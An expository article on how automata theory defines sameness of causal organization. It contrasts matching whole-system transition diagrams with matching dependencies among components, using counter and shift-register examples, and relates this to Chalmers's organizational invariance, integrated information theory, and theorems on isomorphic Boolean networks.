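# Sameness of causal organization in automata: matching whole-system transitions versus matching the dependencies among components

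## States, components and the question of sameness

Two systems have the same causal organization when their states give rise to one another in the same pattern, whatever the systems are made of. Philosophers of mind use the idea to express the view that having a mind depends on how a brain works rather than on its being a brain. Automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines that change state by fixed rules, can define the idea exactly in more than one way. One definition requires only that the total states of the two systems follow one another in the same pattern. A stricter definition also requires that the parts of the two systems depend on one another in the same way. Some pairs of machines meet the first definition but not the second, and researchers on consciousness disagree about which definition counts.

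### Machines with unstructured states

The simplest machine in the theory is the finite-state automaton (FSA). In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) specifies an FSA by listing its inputs, internal states and outputs, and giving a rule of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′) for every pair of state and input. The rule means that if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O′.

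Most of what follows uses one small example, a machine with states A, B, C and D, inputs 0 and 1, and no outputs. On input 0, states A and B lead to A, while C and D lead to B. On input 1, A and B lead to C, while C and D lead to D. The machine's transition diagram has four dots, one per state, and each dot has one outgoing arrow for input 0 and one for input 1. The arrow labeled 0 from A loops back to A, and the arrow labeled 1 from D loops back to D. Once the machine has received at least two inputs, its state records the last two and depends on nothing earlier. Two 0s in a row always lead to A, for example, and two 1s always lead to D.

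A machine without inputs has a simpler diagram, with exactly one arrow leaving each dot. Because there are finitely many dots, any path along the arrows eventually enters a cycle and stays there.

The letters have no inner structure. B can be more like A than like D only in where its arrows go. An FSA description therefore does not specify how many parts the system has.

### Components and what they depend on

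The example comes from a device with parts, a two-bit register in Hanson and Walker's (2019) *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. The left bit copies the input, and the right bit copies the value the left bit had a moment before. Each bit is a component, and its value at a moment, 0 or 1, is its substate. The global state is the list of all substates at a moment. If A stands for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11, the register's global states change exactly as in the diagram just described.

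The dependency graph of a system has one node per component instead of one per global state, and an arrow from component j to component i when the next substate of i depends on the present substate of j. *Isomorphic Boolean networks and dense interaction graphs* (Picard Marchetto and Richard, 2021) defines this dependence exactly for networks of two-valued components. Let f map each global state to its successor, and let f_i give the next value of component i. There is an arrow from j to i if there are two global states x and y that differ only in component j and for which f_i(x) ≠ f_i(y). One such pair is enough, even if j otherwise makes no difference to i. If the machine has inputs, the input must be the same for both states.

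In the register, the states 00 and 10 differ only in the left bit. On input 0 they lead to 00 and 01, which differ in the right bit, so the dependency graph has an arrow from the left bit to the right bit. The states 00 and 01 differ only in the right bit, and for each input they lead to the same next state. The same is true of 10 and 11. No arrow therefore leaves the right bit, not even one back to itself, and the graph's only arrow is the one from left to right.

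The same transition diagram can have a different coding, in which A is still 00 and C is 10, but B is 11 and D is 01.

| State | Next, on input 0 | Next, on input 1 | First coding | Second coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | C | 00 | 00 |
| B | A | C | 01 | 11 |
| C | B | D | 10 | 10 |
| D | B | D | 11 | 01 |

To build a device that runs on the second coding, an engineer has to wire it differently. The right bit must become 1 if the two old bits differ and 0 if they agree. The left bit must follow the same rule and then flip if the input is 1. Under the test, each bit now depends on both bits, because on input 0 the states 01 and 10 both lead to 11 while 00 leads to 00, so a change in either bit alone changes the next value of both. There are now four dependency arrows instead of one, although the transitions among the states A to D are unchanged.

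Two machines can also have the same dependencies among their components but different whole-system transitions. Consider two machines, each with two bits and no input. In the first, both bits become 1 if both were 1, and otherwise 0. In the second, both become 1 if they differed, and otherwise 0. Each bit's next value depends on both current bits in either machine, so the dependency graphs are the same. Yet the first machine has two states that lead to themselves, 00 and 11, and the second has only 00. A dependency graph shows which components affect which, but not how. A serious proposal about "matching the dependencies" therefore has to match the components' rules as well as the arrows between them.

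A global isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing of the global states of two systems that preserves every transition, regardless of the systems' components. In the notation of Picard Marchetto and Richard, it is a permutation π of the global states such that h(π(x)) = π(f(x)) for every x, where f and h are the two systems' transition functions. Translating a state and then letting the second system take a step gives the same result as letting the first system take a step and then translating. A component-wise isomorphism is a global isomorphism built by pairing the components of the two systems and then pairing the substates within each pair of components. It may swap left with right, for example, or exchange 0 and 1 throughout in the left bit. Such changes cannot add or remove an arrow, because two states that differ in a single component before the translation still differ in a single component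 after it. The coding that exchanged B and D was not a component-wise isomorphism.

Most one-to-one pairings between the global states of two machines do not respect components. For two-bit machines, 8 of the 24 pairings do, and for three-bit machines, 48 of the 40,320 do.

### What it takes for a physical system to implement an automaton

Automata are abstract, so a theory that connects them to brains needs an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and an automaton when the system works as the automaton specifies. For an FSA, Chalmers asks for a mapping f from the physical states, inputs and outputs of the system to those of the automaton. For every transition (S, I) → (S′, O′), if the system is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with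 f(o′) = O′. The mapping may send many physical states to one formal state, as when an engineer counts every voltage above some threshold as a 1.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) replies to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. The words "reliably causes" matter because they make the paper's conditions cover what the system would do as well as what it does. Even if the register never visits D today, it must still be true that it would go to B if it were in D and received a 0.

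This condition concerns whole states only. Chalmers thought it too loose for a theory of mind and introduced the combinatorial state automaton (CSA), first published in *On implementing a computation* (1994). The state of a CSA is a vector [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ] instead of a bare label. Each element has finitely many possible values and its own rule, which determines its next value from the old vector and the input. Often the rule uses only a few of the old elements. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update together, a cell's next value depends only on nearby cells. The register is a two-element CSA under the first coding and a different CSA under the second, though both correspond to the same four-state FSA.

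On Chalmers's account, a physical system implements a CSA if its internal states can be divided into substates that map, element by element, onto the CSA's substates, so that the system's state transitions reliably match those of the CSA. He also requires each element of the CSA's state vector to correspond to a separate part of the physical system that can vary independently of the other parts. This can be called the independence condition. In the 1996 paper, he stipulates that the parts be distinct physical regions, but allows that a weaker requirement might be enough.

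A device could have, as its only lasting state, the position of a dial with four settings, which a mechanism turns according to the input as the table requires. This device would implement the FSA but neither of the two CSAs, because it does not have two parts that vary separately. Painting "01" next to a setting would not give it two such parts. A register with the first wiring also fails to implement the second CSA with its own two bits as the elements, because the bits do not influence each other as the second set of rules requires.

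A finite CSA has no more computing power than an FSA because, as Chalmers points out, there is always an FSA with the same input–output behavior. That FSA's table has just as many rows as the CSA's. But the CSA sets a stricter standard for the physical system, which must contain a causal interaction among separate parts.

### Organizational invariance

Functionalism in the philosophy of mind is the doctrine that what makes something a pain or a belief is its role in a system, meaning its causal relations to stimulation, behavior and other mental states, and not its internal constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the standard consequence: if pain is whatever state plays a certain role, and stimulation of certain nerve fibers plays it in humans, then silicon-based Martians could be in pain too, if some state of theirs plays the same role. Putnam's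 early version identified mental states with the states in a machine table, that is, the states of an FSA or its probabilistic counterpart. The encyclopedia notes that these are total states of a system, and that most later functionalists preferred to define mental states by their places in a psychological theory. A person can have a pain and a belief at once, and it is awkward to treat the two as one undivided state.

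Chalmers applies the same idea to conscious experience in a bolder form. His principle of organizational invariance (Chalmers 1995, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*) holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. He supports it with a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace neurons one at a time. He means the principle as a law of nature, so being able to imagine an exception without contradiction is not an objection to it. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states, because otherwise his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization.

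The principle has no definite content until someone defines "same organization". If it means giving the same responses to the same inputs, then a giant lookup table that gives a person's answers would have that person's experiences. If it means sameness in every physical detail, then the principle covers only perfect duplicates, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The looser the definition, the more pairs of systems count as alike in experience under the principle, and the more its defenders have to prove. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism, each of which treats a different level of functional organization as the one critical for consciousness.

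Chalmers defines a functional organization by specifying a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs. This definition describes a CSA, though it doesn't use that name. In the 2012 paper, he calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of, its causal topology, and he regards the CSA as the perfect formalization of this idea.

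Chalmers explains "fine enough grain" as a level fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he expects the level of neurons to suffice in the brain. But one can also treat an entire system as a single component whose substates are all its global states. That description is a CSA with a vector of length one, and with outputs attached it determines behavior completely. If behavior were the only test of grain, any two systems with matching transition diagrams would therefore share their organization. Chalmers clearly has something finer in mind, so the reason for requiring it must be something other than behavior.

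### Which kind of matching matters

Two systems could count as the same when their global states can be paired, or only when their components and dependencies can be paired as well. Hanson and Walker take the first view. They argue that any quantitative theory of consciousness should be invariant under isomorphisms of the transition diagram, and they regard the binary code for the states as an arbitrary choice of labels. By that standard, no theory may assign different amounts of consciousness to two systems that differ only as the two registers do.

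Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi take the other side. They work on integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible causal structure and measures the amount of consciousness by a quantity written Φ. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) observe that systems with equivalent global dynamics can still differ in how their subsets of elements specify causes and effects, though people often treat such systems as equivalent for all relevant purposes. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small networks that each count eight inputs and then switch on an output, like a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. The networks have the same transition diagram, but the theory ascribes different causal structures to them.

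One can doubt that matching transitions is enough without accepting IIT. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) finds formal transition structure too weak a basis for sameness of mind, and contrasts Putnam's machine tables with Chalmers's principle on this point. A companion proposal, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), restates organizational invariance in terms of a system's own state distinctions, its counterfactual dependencies and its responses to interventions. The test for an arrow in the dependency graph is already a simple intervention, in which one component is changed, the others are held fixed, and the result is observed at the next step.

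Chalmers's principle is that matching the dependencies among components is sufficient for the same experience. If two systems are component-wise isomorphic and in corresponding states, what it is like to be one is the same as what it is like to be the other. Chalmers does not claim that matching is also necessary, which would mean that systems whose components depend on one another differently could never have the same experience. That claim is hard to believe at the level of neurons. A brain that has just lost one neuron is not component-wise isomorphic to the brain it was before, because it has fewer components, but presumably its owner's experience can stay the same.

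Anyone who holds that matching global states is sufficient for having the same experience must also hold that matching dependencies is sufficient, because every component-wise isomorphism is also a global one. If some conscious system has a counterpart with the same transitions but different wiring, they must also deny that matching dependencies is necessary. Someone who rejects the sufficiency of global states needs only one pair of systems that are alike in every transition but differ in experience because their parts depend on one another differently. They can accept that many other differences in wiring make no difference to experience.

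## Two three-bit machines with the same transitions and different dependencies

The two codings of the two-bit register already show a mismatch between transitions and dependencies, but its inputs complicate the picture. Two machines with three bits each and no inputs show the mismatch more plainly. Machine A is a counter and machine B is a shift register. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the present values of the bits, the machines follow these rules:

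- Counter: (x₁, x₂, x₃) → (not x₁, x₁ xor x₂, x₃ xor (x₁ and x₂))
- Shift register: (x₁, x₂, x₃) → (x₂, x₃, x₁ xor (x₂ or not x₃))

"Xor" is the exclusive or, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. All three bits update at the same time, and each takes its new value from the old values.

### One cycle through eight states

Both machines start at 000 and apply their rules over and over.

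| Step | Counter | Shift register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 011 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 011 | 110 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

At step 8 both machines return to 000. Each has passed through all eight global states, so each transition diagram is a single ring of eight. Pairing the two states in each row gives a global isomorphism, because the states in each row lead to those in the next, and the last row leads back to the first.

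The counter counts its steps in binary, with the ones digit on the left. At step 3 it reads 110, which is one plus two. It follows the rules for adding 1 by hand: the ones digit always flips, the twos digit flips if the ones digit was 1, and the fours digit flips if the other two digits were both 1.

The shift register moves its bits one place to the left and computes a new bit for the right-hand end. Its successive states are the strings that appear in a three-digit window sliding around a ring of the digits 00010111. Every three-digit string occurs exactly once in that ring, so the machine goes through all eight states before it repeats one. Aracena, Bridoux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Bounded-Degree Automata Networks*, use feedback shift registers like this one to build long cycles from components, most of which just copy a neighbor.

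Either machine would be easy to build. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) design the counter as a circuit for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Each bit is a flip-flop, a small circuit that stores a binary value and can change it only on a clock signal. At each count, the first flip-flop changes its value, the second changes if the first holds a 1, and the third changes if the first two both hold a 1.

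### Which bits depend on which

Changing one bit at a time reveals the dependency arrows. In the counter, the next value of bit 1 depends only on bit 1. The next value of bit 2 is the xor of bits 1 and 2, so it depends on both, since changing either input of an xor changes the result.

The next value of bit 3 depends on all three bits. Changing bit 3 always changes its own next value. Changing bit 1 changes the next value of bit 3 only if bit 2 is 1. For example, 010 and 110 lead to 110 and 001, which have different third bits. Similarly, changing bit 2 changes the next value of bit 3 only if bit 1 is 1, as with 100 and 110, which lead to 010 and 001.

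In the shift register, bit 1 copies bit 2 and bit 2 copies bit 3. The next value of bit 3 depends on all three bits. Changing bit 1 always changes it. Changing bit 2 changes it if bit 3 is 1 (001 leads to 010, but 011 leads to 111). Changing bit 3 changes it if bit 2 is 0 (000 leads to 001, but 001 leads to 010).

| Next value of | Counter: depends on | Shift register: depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | 1 | 2 |
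| Bit 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Bit 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The counter therefore has six dependency arrows and the shift register has five. The counter is a cascade, meaning that each component depends only on itself and earlier components. The shift register contains a loop from bit 1 to bit 3 to bit 2 and back to bit 1, so renumbering its bits cannot turn it into a cascade.

An experiment would show the difference. If someone forces the third bit from 0 to 1 while each machine is at 000, the counter continues through 101, 011 and 111 instead of 100, 010 and 110. The change never affects its first two bits. In the shift register, two bits differ from the undisturbed run after one step, and all three differ after two steps, when the machine is at 101 instead of 010.

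This intervention puts the counter four steps ahead in its cycle and the shift register only one step ahead. The ring of eight states alone does not determine either result, because it fixes which state follows which but not which pairs of states differ in just one bit. The test for a dependency arrow needs such pairs.

Other codings of the ring give other dependencies. For comparison with the counter, Hanson and Walker randomly assign three-bit codes to the eight stages of the count. The resulting machine goes from 000 through 110, 010, 101, 111, 011, 001 and 100. Under the test, each bit depends on all three bits, including itself, so the machine has all nine possible arrows.

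No coding gives fewer than five arrows. Each bit needs at least one incoming arrow, because a bit with none would have a constant next value and the machine could never return to half of its states. Aracena and colleagues also prove that if a machine has three or more two-valued components and a single cycle through all its states, some component must depend on at least three components. In such a cycle, each bit's rule must give 0 for half the states and 1 for the other half. Among rules with at most two inputs, only copying, negation, xor and negated xor do this. An algebraic argument, with a computer search for the three-bit case, shows that machines with three or more bits built only from these rules never have a single cycle through all their states. The minimum for three bits is therefore three arrows into one bit and one into each of the others, and the shift register attains it.

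A cascade on this ring always needs six dependencies. Its third bit has to change an odd number of times while the first two run through their four states, or it would return to its old value too early. Only a rule that uses both earlier bits can make this happen. So the version with no feedback between bits does not have the fewest dependencies.

### Three relations between machines

Global isomorphism, component-wise isomorphism and having the same dependency graph are three relations that are easy to confuse. Two machines have the same dependency graph if we can pair their components so that one machine has an arrow from j to i exactly when the other has an arrow from j's partner to i's partner.

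Component-wise isomorphism implies global isomorphism by definition. It also preserves the dependency graph. Let π be a component-wise isomorphism from a machine f to a machine h, and write i* for the partner of component i. Suppose that f has an arrow from j to i. Then some states x and y differ only in component j but have f_i(x) ≠ f_i(y). Because π translates each component separately, π(x) and π(y) differ only in component j*. In h, they lead to π(f(x)) and π(f(y)), since π preserves transitions. These next states differ in component i*, because π translates the substates of each component one-to-one. So h has an arrow from j* to i*. The inverse of π is also component-wise, so the same argument in reverse shows that h has no other arrows.

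The counter and the shift register show that globally isomorphic machines can have different dependency graphs. *Analogous Dynamics of Boolean Network* (Delaplace, 2014) gives a smaller example with two two-bit machines. In the first, the first bit copies the second and the second takes the opposite of the first, so the states run 00, 01, 11, 10 and back to 00. The other machine consists of the first two bits of the counter, and its states run 00, 10, 01, 11 and back to 00. Both transition diagrams are rings of four states, but the first machine has two dependency arrows, which form a loop, and the second has three, which form a cascade.

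Conversely, machines can have the same dependencies and different transitions, as the earlier two-bit pair did, and one bit is enough to show this. A bit that keeps its value and a bit that flips at every step each depend only on their own previous value, but each state of the first leads to itself, while the two states of the second alternate.

Two machines can even be globally isomorphic and have the same dependency graph without being component-wise isomorphic. In one two-bit machine, the left bit flips at every step and the right bit never changes. In another, both bits flip at every step. Both machines have two cycles of length two, and in both, each bit depends only on itself. But every transition changes one bit in the first machine and two in the second. A component-wise isomorphism preserves the number of bits in which two states differ, so none exists here. Matching the transition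 graphs and the dependency graphs separately therefore does not establish that two machines have the same components doing the same things.

The counter and the shift register fail the strictest test under every possible pairing of their states, not just the one in the table. There are eight global isomorphisms between them, one for each possible partner of the counter's 000, because that choice determines all the other partners as we follow the arrows around the two rings. If any of the eight were component-wise, the dependency graphs would have the same number of arrows, and they do not.

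All of these examples assume that a machine's bits update together. Delaplace also considers machines in which one bit updates at a time, so a state can have several possible successors. His two-bit pair is then no longer globally isomorphic. Counting only updates that change the state, the machine with the loop has four transitions and the other has six. Each of these transitions joins two states that differ in a single bit, so the diagram contains some information about the components that it lacked when the bits updated together.

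### How many organizations share the ring

A relabelling of a machine is a permutation of its global states. A three-bit machine has eight global states, so it has 8! = 40,320 relabellings. Only 48 of these, or one in 840, preserve the division into components. Each of the 48 permutes the three bits in one of 3! = 6 ways and exchanges 0 and 1 in one of the 2³ = 8 subsets of the bits.

If we put the eight states at the corners of a cube so that neighboring corners differ in one bit, the 48 relabellings are the cube's symmetries, including reflections. For n bits, there are 2ⁿ · n! such relabellings. Delaplace shows that these are exactly the relabellings that turn every machine with one-at-a-time updates into another such machine.

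Circuit designers knew the distinction long before anyone applied it to consciousness. An engineer who builds a machine from a transition table has to assign a binary code to each state. Hartmanis (1961) looked for assignments under which each new bit depends on as few old bits as possible, since these generally make the circuit cheaper. Engineers have generally counted two assignments as the same if they differ only in the order of the bits or in swapping 0 and 1 in some of the bits, according to Rhyne and Noe, in *On the Number of Distinct State Assignments for a Sequential Machine*. By that standard, an eight-state machine has 840 different three-bit assignments.

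*On the number of symmetry types of Boolean functions of n variables* gives the physical reason for the convention, treating it as immaterial how one numbers the leads of a switching network or which of a lead's two states one calls 0. Rhyne and Noe point out that exchanging 0 and 1 can change the cost of the control logic if the memory elements are D flip-flops, a common type, but it cannot change which bits depend on which.

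At least 105 different organizations share the eight-state ring, if two machines count as having the same organization when they are component-wise isomorphic. A three-bit machine with a single eight-state cycle can visit the seven states after 000 in any order, so there are 7! = 5,040 such machines. Albantakis and Tononi use this set to measure how far systems with the same global dynamics can differ in their causal structure. Each machine is component-wise isomorphic to at most 48 machines in the set, counting itself, so the set contains at least 5,040 / 48 = 105 organizations.

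The exact number is 120, which is larger than 105 because some of the 48 relabellings can turn a machine into itself. For example, exchanging 0 and 1 in the counter's third bit leaves the counter's rules unchanged, so only 24 machines share its organization. The shift register has no such symmetry, so it belongs to a full group of 48 machines.

By Burnside's lemma, a standard theorem on counting with symmetries, the number of organizations equals the average number of machines that a relabelling leaves unchanged. The relabelling that does nothing leaves all 5,040 unchanged. Thirteen relabellings exchange the states in four pairs, and each leaves 48 machines unchanged. Twelve move the states around two rings of four, and each leaves 8 unchanged. The other 22 leave no machine unchanged. The total is 5,760, and dividing it by the 48 relabellings gives 120 organizations.

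With two bits, the same method gives only two organizations for a ring of four, and Delaplace's pair contains one of each. With three bits it gives 120, but this count includes organizations that differ only in their components' rules and have the same dependency graph. There are only 104 possible dependency graphs on three components, disregarding which component is which, so some of the 120 organizations must share a graph. A theory based only on dependency graphs would therefore distinguish fewer than 120 organizations, and a theory based only on the ring would treat them all as the same.

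### Why inputs do not restore the dependencies

A machine's responses to inputs do not reveal its parts if the transition diagram is the only record of those responses. A machine with inputs has a separate transition map f_s for each input s. Any relabelling π of the global states defines a new machine with maps h_s = π ∘ f_s ∘ π⁻¹ for every input s. Each h_s translates the new machine's present state back into the old machine's state, applies the old machine's step, and translates the result forward.

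So h_s(π(x)) = π(f_s(x)) for every state x and input s. If the two machines start in paired states and receive the same inputs, they always remain in paired states. The second coding of Hanson and Walker's two-bit register is an example, since the same exchange of the codes for B and D worked for both inputs.

Suppose the tollbooth's machine advances when a coin arrives and otherwise stays in its current state. The counter still has six dependency arrows, because each of its bits already depended on itself. In the shift register, every bit must keep its value when no coin arrives, so bits 1 and 2 gain arrows to themselves and the total rises from five to seven. The two machines' transition diagrams still match in every transition and input.

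The transition diagram doesn't show whether an input changes one bit or several. If the counter has a button that flips only its third bit, pressing it moves the counter four steps ahead in its cycle. The shift register can have a button that makes the same four-step jump, but there the jump from 000 to 011 changes two bits, and the jump from 010 to 110 changes one. When someone presses this button, the next value of every bit in the shift register depends on all three present values, so the shift register has all nine dependency arrows, while the counter still has six.

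Outputs make no difference either if they are just labels on the global states, because the new machine can give at π(x) whatever output the old one gave at x. The barrier is an easy case because Hanson and Walker use 000 as the code that lifts it in both circuits, so even the motor can stay the same. The pairing of the counter with the shift register also matches 000 with 000.

This changes if something outside the machine is connected to particular bits and has to stay connected in the same way. Albantakis and Tononi couple a three-bit system to a fourth bit, its environment, which flips whenever the other three are 111. Replacing the three-bit system with another that has the same transition diagram, without adjusting the environment, typically changes the behavior of the whole. A lamp that follows this rule would flip two steps earlier in the cycle if the shift register replaced the counter,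 because the shift register reaches 111 at step 5 instead of step 7.

The lamp's connections therefore carry information about the bits that is missing from the ring of eight states. But an engineer can restore the original timing by making the lamp respond to 100 instead. The lamp and the three bits then form a four-bit system whose transitions match those of the counter with its lamp, although the dependencies among the bits still differ.

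## How far a transition diagram fixes the dependency graph

The ring of eight states allows as few as five dependency arrows and as many as nine. Picard Marchetto and Richard ask what other transition diagrams allow, a question nobody seemed to have studied before. They take a network f with n two-valued components, relabel its global states in every possible way, and collect the dependency graphs of the resulting networks in a set, 𝒢(f). All these networks have the same transition diagram, so the diagram determines which graphs belong to the set. The diagram determines the dependency graph completely only if the set has one member.

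Two kinds of network meet that condition. In the identity network, every state leads to itself under any relabelling, so each component depends only on itself. In a constant network, all states lead to the same state, so no component depends on anything and the graph has no arrows, whatever label that state has.

### Every component can depend on every other

In a three-bit example from Picard Marchetto and Richard, the first bit copies the second, the second takes the opposite of the first, and the third becomes 1 if the second was 1 and the third was 0. The dependency graph has four arrows. Suppose we swap the state names 000 and 101 and leave the other six unchanged.

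| State | Next state, original names | Next state, after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 101 |
| 001 | 010 | 010 |
| 010 | 111 | 111 |
| 011 | 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 000 | 101 |
| 101 | 000 | 010 |
| 110 | 101 | 000 |
| 111 | 100 | 100 |

In the last column, 010 leads to 111 and 110 leads to 000, so changing the first bit alone can change all three next values. Changing the third bit alone can also change all three, as 000 and 001 show. The second bit affects all three too, but showing this takes two comparisons. The states 100 and 110 lead to 101 and 000, which differ in the first and third bits, while 000 and 010 lead to 101 and 111, which differ in the second. Each bit therefore affects every next value, so one exchange of names has raised the number of arrows in the dependency graph from four to nine, the maximum.

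Picard Marchetto and Richard prove that if a network has five or more two-valued components and is neither constant nor the identity, some relabelling of its states makes every component depend on every component, itself included. They split the proof into three cases, and the case of a network with many fixed points (states that lead to themselves) is short enough to give here.

The lemma is that a network with n components and at least 2n fixed points, other than the identity, has a relabelling with all n² arrows. Take n = 5, so there are at least ten fixed points. Since the network isn't the identity, some state c leads to a different state d. The state d may itself be a fixed point, but at least nine others remain. We name the states as follows:

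- Nine fixed points get the names 00000, 10000, 01000, 00100, 00010, 00001, 11100, 11010 and 11001.
- The state c gets the name 11000, and d gets 00111.
- All other states share out the remaining names in any order.

Each component now depends on itself. For example, 00000 and 10000 differ in the first bit, and both are fixed points, so their next states also differ in that bit. The other arrows come from the state 11000. Changing any one of its bits gives 01000, 10000, 11100, 11010 or 11001, all of which are fixed points. But 11000 goes to 00111, which reverses every bit. So if we change bit i of 11000, the next state changes in every bit except i. Every component therefore affects every other, and all 25 arrows are present. The same naming works for larger n.

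The second case covers networks with at least n cycles of three or more states, and the third covers networks with a group of at least 2n states, none of which leads to a member of the group. At least one of the three cases always applies. If a five-bit network falls under neither of the first two, it has at most nine fixed points and at most four cycles of three or more states. Removing the fixed points and one state from each of those cycles leaves at least 19 of the 32 states. The only cycles among the remaining states have two states, so we can color them with two colors so that no state leads to one of its own color. One color then has at least ten states, the minimum for the third case.

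With four bits, the same count leaves only six states, but the third case needs a group of eight, so the argument fails. A computer check confirmed the theorem for three bits. The theorem is false for two bits, because the ring of four states in Delaplace's example can have a dependency graph with two or three arrows but never all four.

### The complete graph is never the only one

A transition diagram would also determine its dependency graph if it forced every component to depend on every component. Picard Marchetto and Richard show, by counting pairs of states, that no such diagram exists for five or more components.

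Suppose that the next value of component i does not depend on another component j. Let A be the set of states in which component i is 1, which is half of all states, and pair each state with the one that differs from it only in component j. The two states in a pair are either both in A or both outside it, and they either both lead into A or both lead outside it. So the number of states that lead into A is even, and so is the number of states in A that lead into A. Conversely, if half of the states form a set for which these two numbers are even, we can assign component values to the states so that the dependency graph has no arrow from j to i.

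Picard Marchetto and Richard find such a set by starting with all the states and removing two at a time, keeping both numbers even. They sort the remaining states by three yes-or-no properties and show that a suitable pair exists as long as more than 16 states are left. A five-bit network has 32 states, so they can keep removing pairs until half the states remain.

For five or more two-valued components, only the identity and the constant networks have transition diagrams that determine the dependency graph. Every other diagram allows the complete graph and at least one graph with fewer arrows.

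Some diagrams nevertheless force many arrows. Picard Marchetto and Richard construct, for every n, a network of n components for which every relabelling has at least n²/9 arrows. For ten or more components, their network has a group of about 2^(n/4) states that all lead to one member z of the group, and every other state is a fixed point. If changing one bit of a state in the group gives a state outside it, the new state is fixed while the old one leads to z, so that bit affects every component in which the new state differs from z. Keeping the arrows few would therefore require most one-bit changes to give states inside the group. But if the states in a set have on average d neighbors in the set, where neighbors differ in one bit, the set must contain at least 2^d states. With fewer than n²/9 arrows, the states in some part of the group would average more than n/3 neighbors within that part,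 so it would contain more than 2^(n/3) states, which is more than the whole group has.

With 100 components, every labelling of this diagram has at least 1,112 of the 10,000 possible arrows. *Interaction graphs of isomorphic automata networks I* (Bridoux, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) raises the bound to n²/4, rounded down, which is 2,500 arrows here. It also extends the other results to components with more than two values. With three or more values per component, every network except the identity and the constants has a relabelling with all arrows, even if it has fewer than five components. Every diagram also has a labelling in which the number of inputs to some component is within a limit that depends only on the number of values. So if there are enough components relative to the number of values, the complete graph is again never the only possible dependency graph.

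### Diagrams that nearly any graph can produce

At the opposite extreme, a diagram would not constrain the dependencies at all. Bridoux, Picard Marchetto and Richard (2024), in *Interaction graphs of isomorphic automata networks II*, call a network universal if its relabellings produce every dependency graph on its components except the one without arrows. This exception is unavoidable because only constant networks have a graph without arrows.

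With two components, a universal network needs at least nine values per component. An example with nine values follows, in three versions with different wiring. Let g be the rule that gives 0 for the values 0 to 3, 1 for 4 and 5, 2 for 6 and 7, and 3 for 8. Let k be the rule that gives 0 for the values 0 to 5, and 1 for 6 to 8.

| Dependency arrows | Next value of component 1 | Next value of component 2 |
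|---|---|---|
| From 1 to itself | g(x₁) | 0 |
| From 1 to 2 | 0 | g(x₁) |
| From 1 to itself and from 2 to itself | k(x₁) | k(x₂) |

In all three versions, 36 of the 81 global states lead to the state 00, which is a fixed point. Another 18 lead to a second state, 18 to a third and 9 to a fourth, and each of those three states then leads to 00. The transition diagrams are therefore the same. In the first version, all the activity is in one component and the other is inert. In the second, one component drives the other and neither has any memory. In the third, the two components do not affect each other.

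Bridoux and colleagues prove that three graphs of these kinds are enough to establish universality for any number of components: one with a single self-arrow, one whose only arrows are a self-arrow on every component, and one with no loops and no path longer than one arrow. So all 15 non-empty graphs on two components can produce the diagram just described.

Bridoux and colleagues show that a universal network with n components, each taking q values, exists if and only if q is a product of n whole numbers q₁, …, qₙ for which (q₁ − 1)(q₂ − 1)…(qₙ − 1) is at least 2ⁿ. For two components, 9 = 3 × 3 qualifies because 2 × 2 = 4, and 10 = 2 × 5 qualifies because 1 × 4 = 4, but 11 does not because it is prime. The smallest q that works is 3ⁿ, so ten components would need 59,049 values each. They concede that this is far from the usual idea of a network, in which each component is simple and the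 complexity comes from the number of components and their connections.

The result is nearly as strong for components with any fixed number of values from three upwards. For each number of components n, the proof gives a network whose relabellings produce every dependency graph that has a directed cycle through all n components. Almost all large graphs have such a cycle, so the share of graphs produced approaches 100% as n grows.

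Two-valued components are more restrictive, because a bit that depends on just one other bit must copy or reverse it and so loses no information. Every network whose graph is a single directed cycle through all the bits is therefore a bijection, meaning that each global state has exactly one predecessor. A second graph might contain such a cycle but give every bit exactly two inputs. A bijection with this graph could use only xor and negated xor as its rules, for the same reason as a single cycle through all states. But these rules send 00…0 and 11…1 to the same state, so no network with the second graph is a bijection, and no binary diagram can have both graphs.

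The main question Bridoux and colleagues leave open is whether some binary diagrams allow almost all graphs. There are 2^(n²) graphs on n components. For large n, they construct a diagram that allows nearly 2^((n−1)²) of them, a share that shrinks to zero as n grows, and they prove that no diagram allows more than 2^(n²) − 2^(n²/2), which is close to all. The problem is much easier with a few spare bits. For instance, there is a twelve-bit diagram that can be labelled to give any pattern of dependencies among eight of its bits.

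### What a diagram forces

A few features of the dependency graph do follow from the diagram. A 1980 theorem by François Robert implies that a network whose dependency graph has no loops, counting self-arrows as loops, reaches the same fixed point from every starting state. So if a diagram has two fixed points, or a cycle of two or more states, the dependency graph has a loop under every labelling of the diagram.

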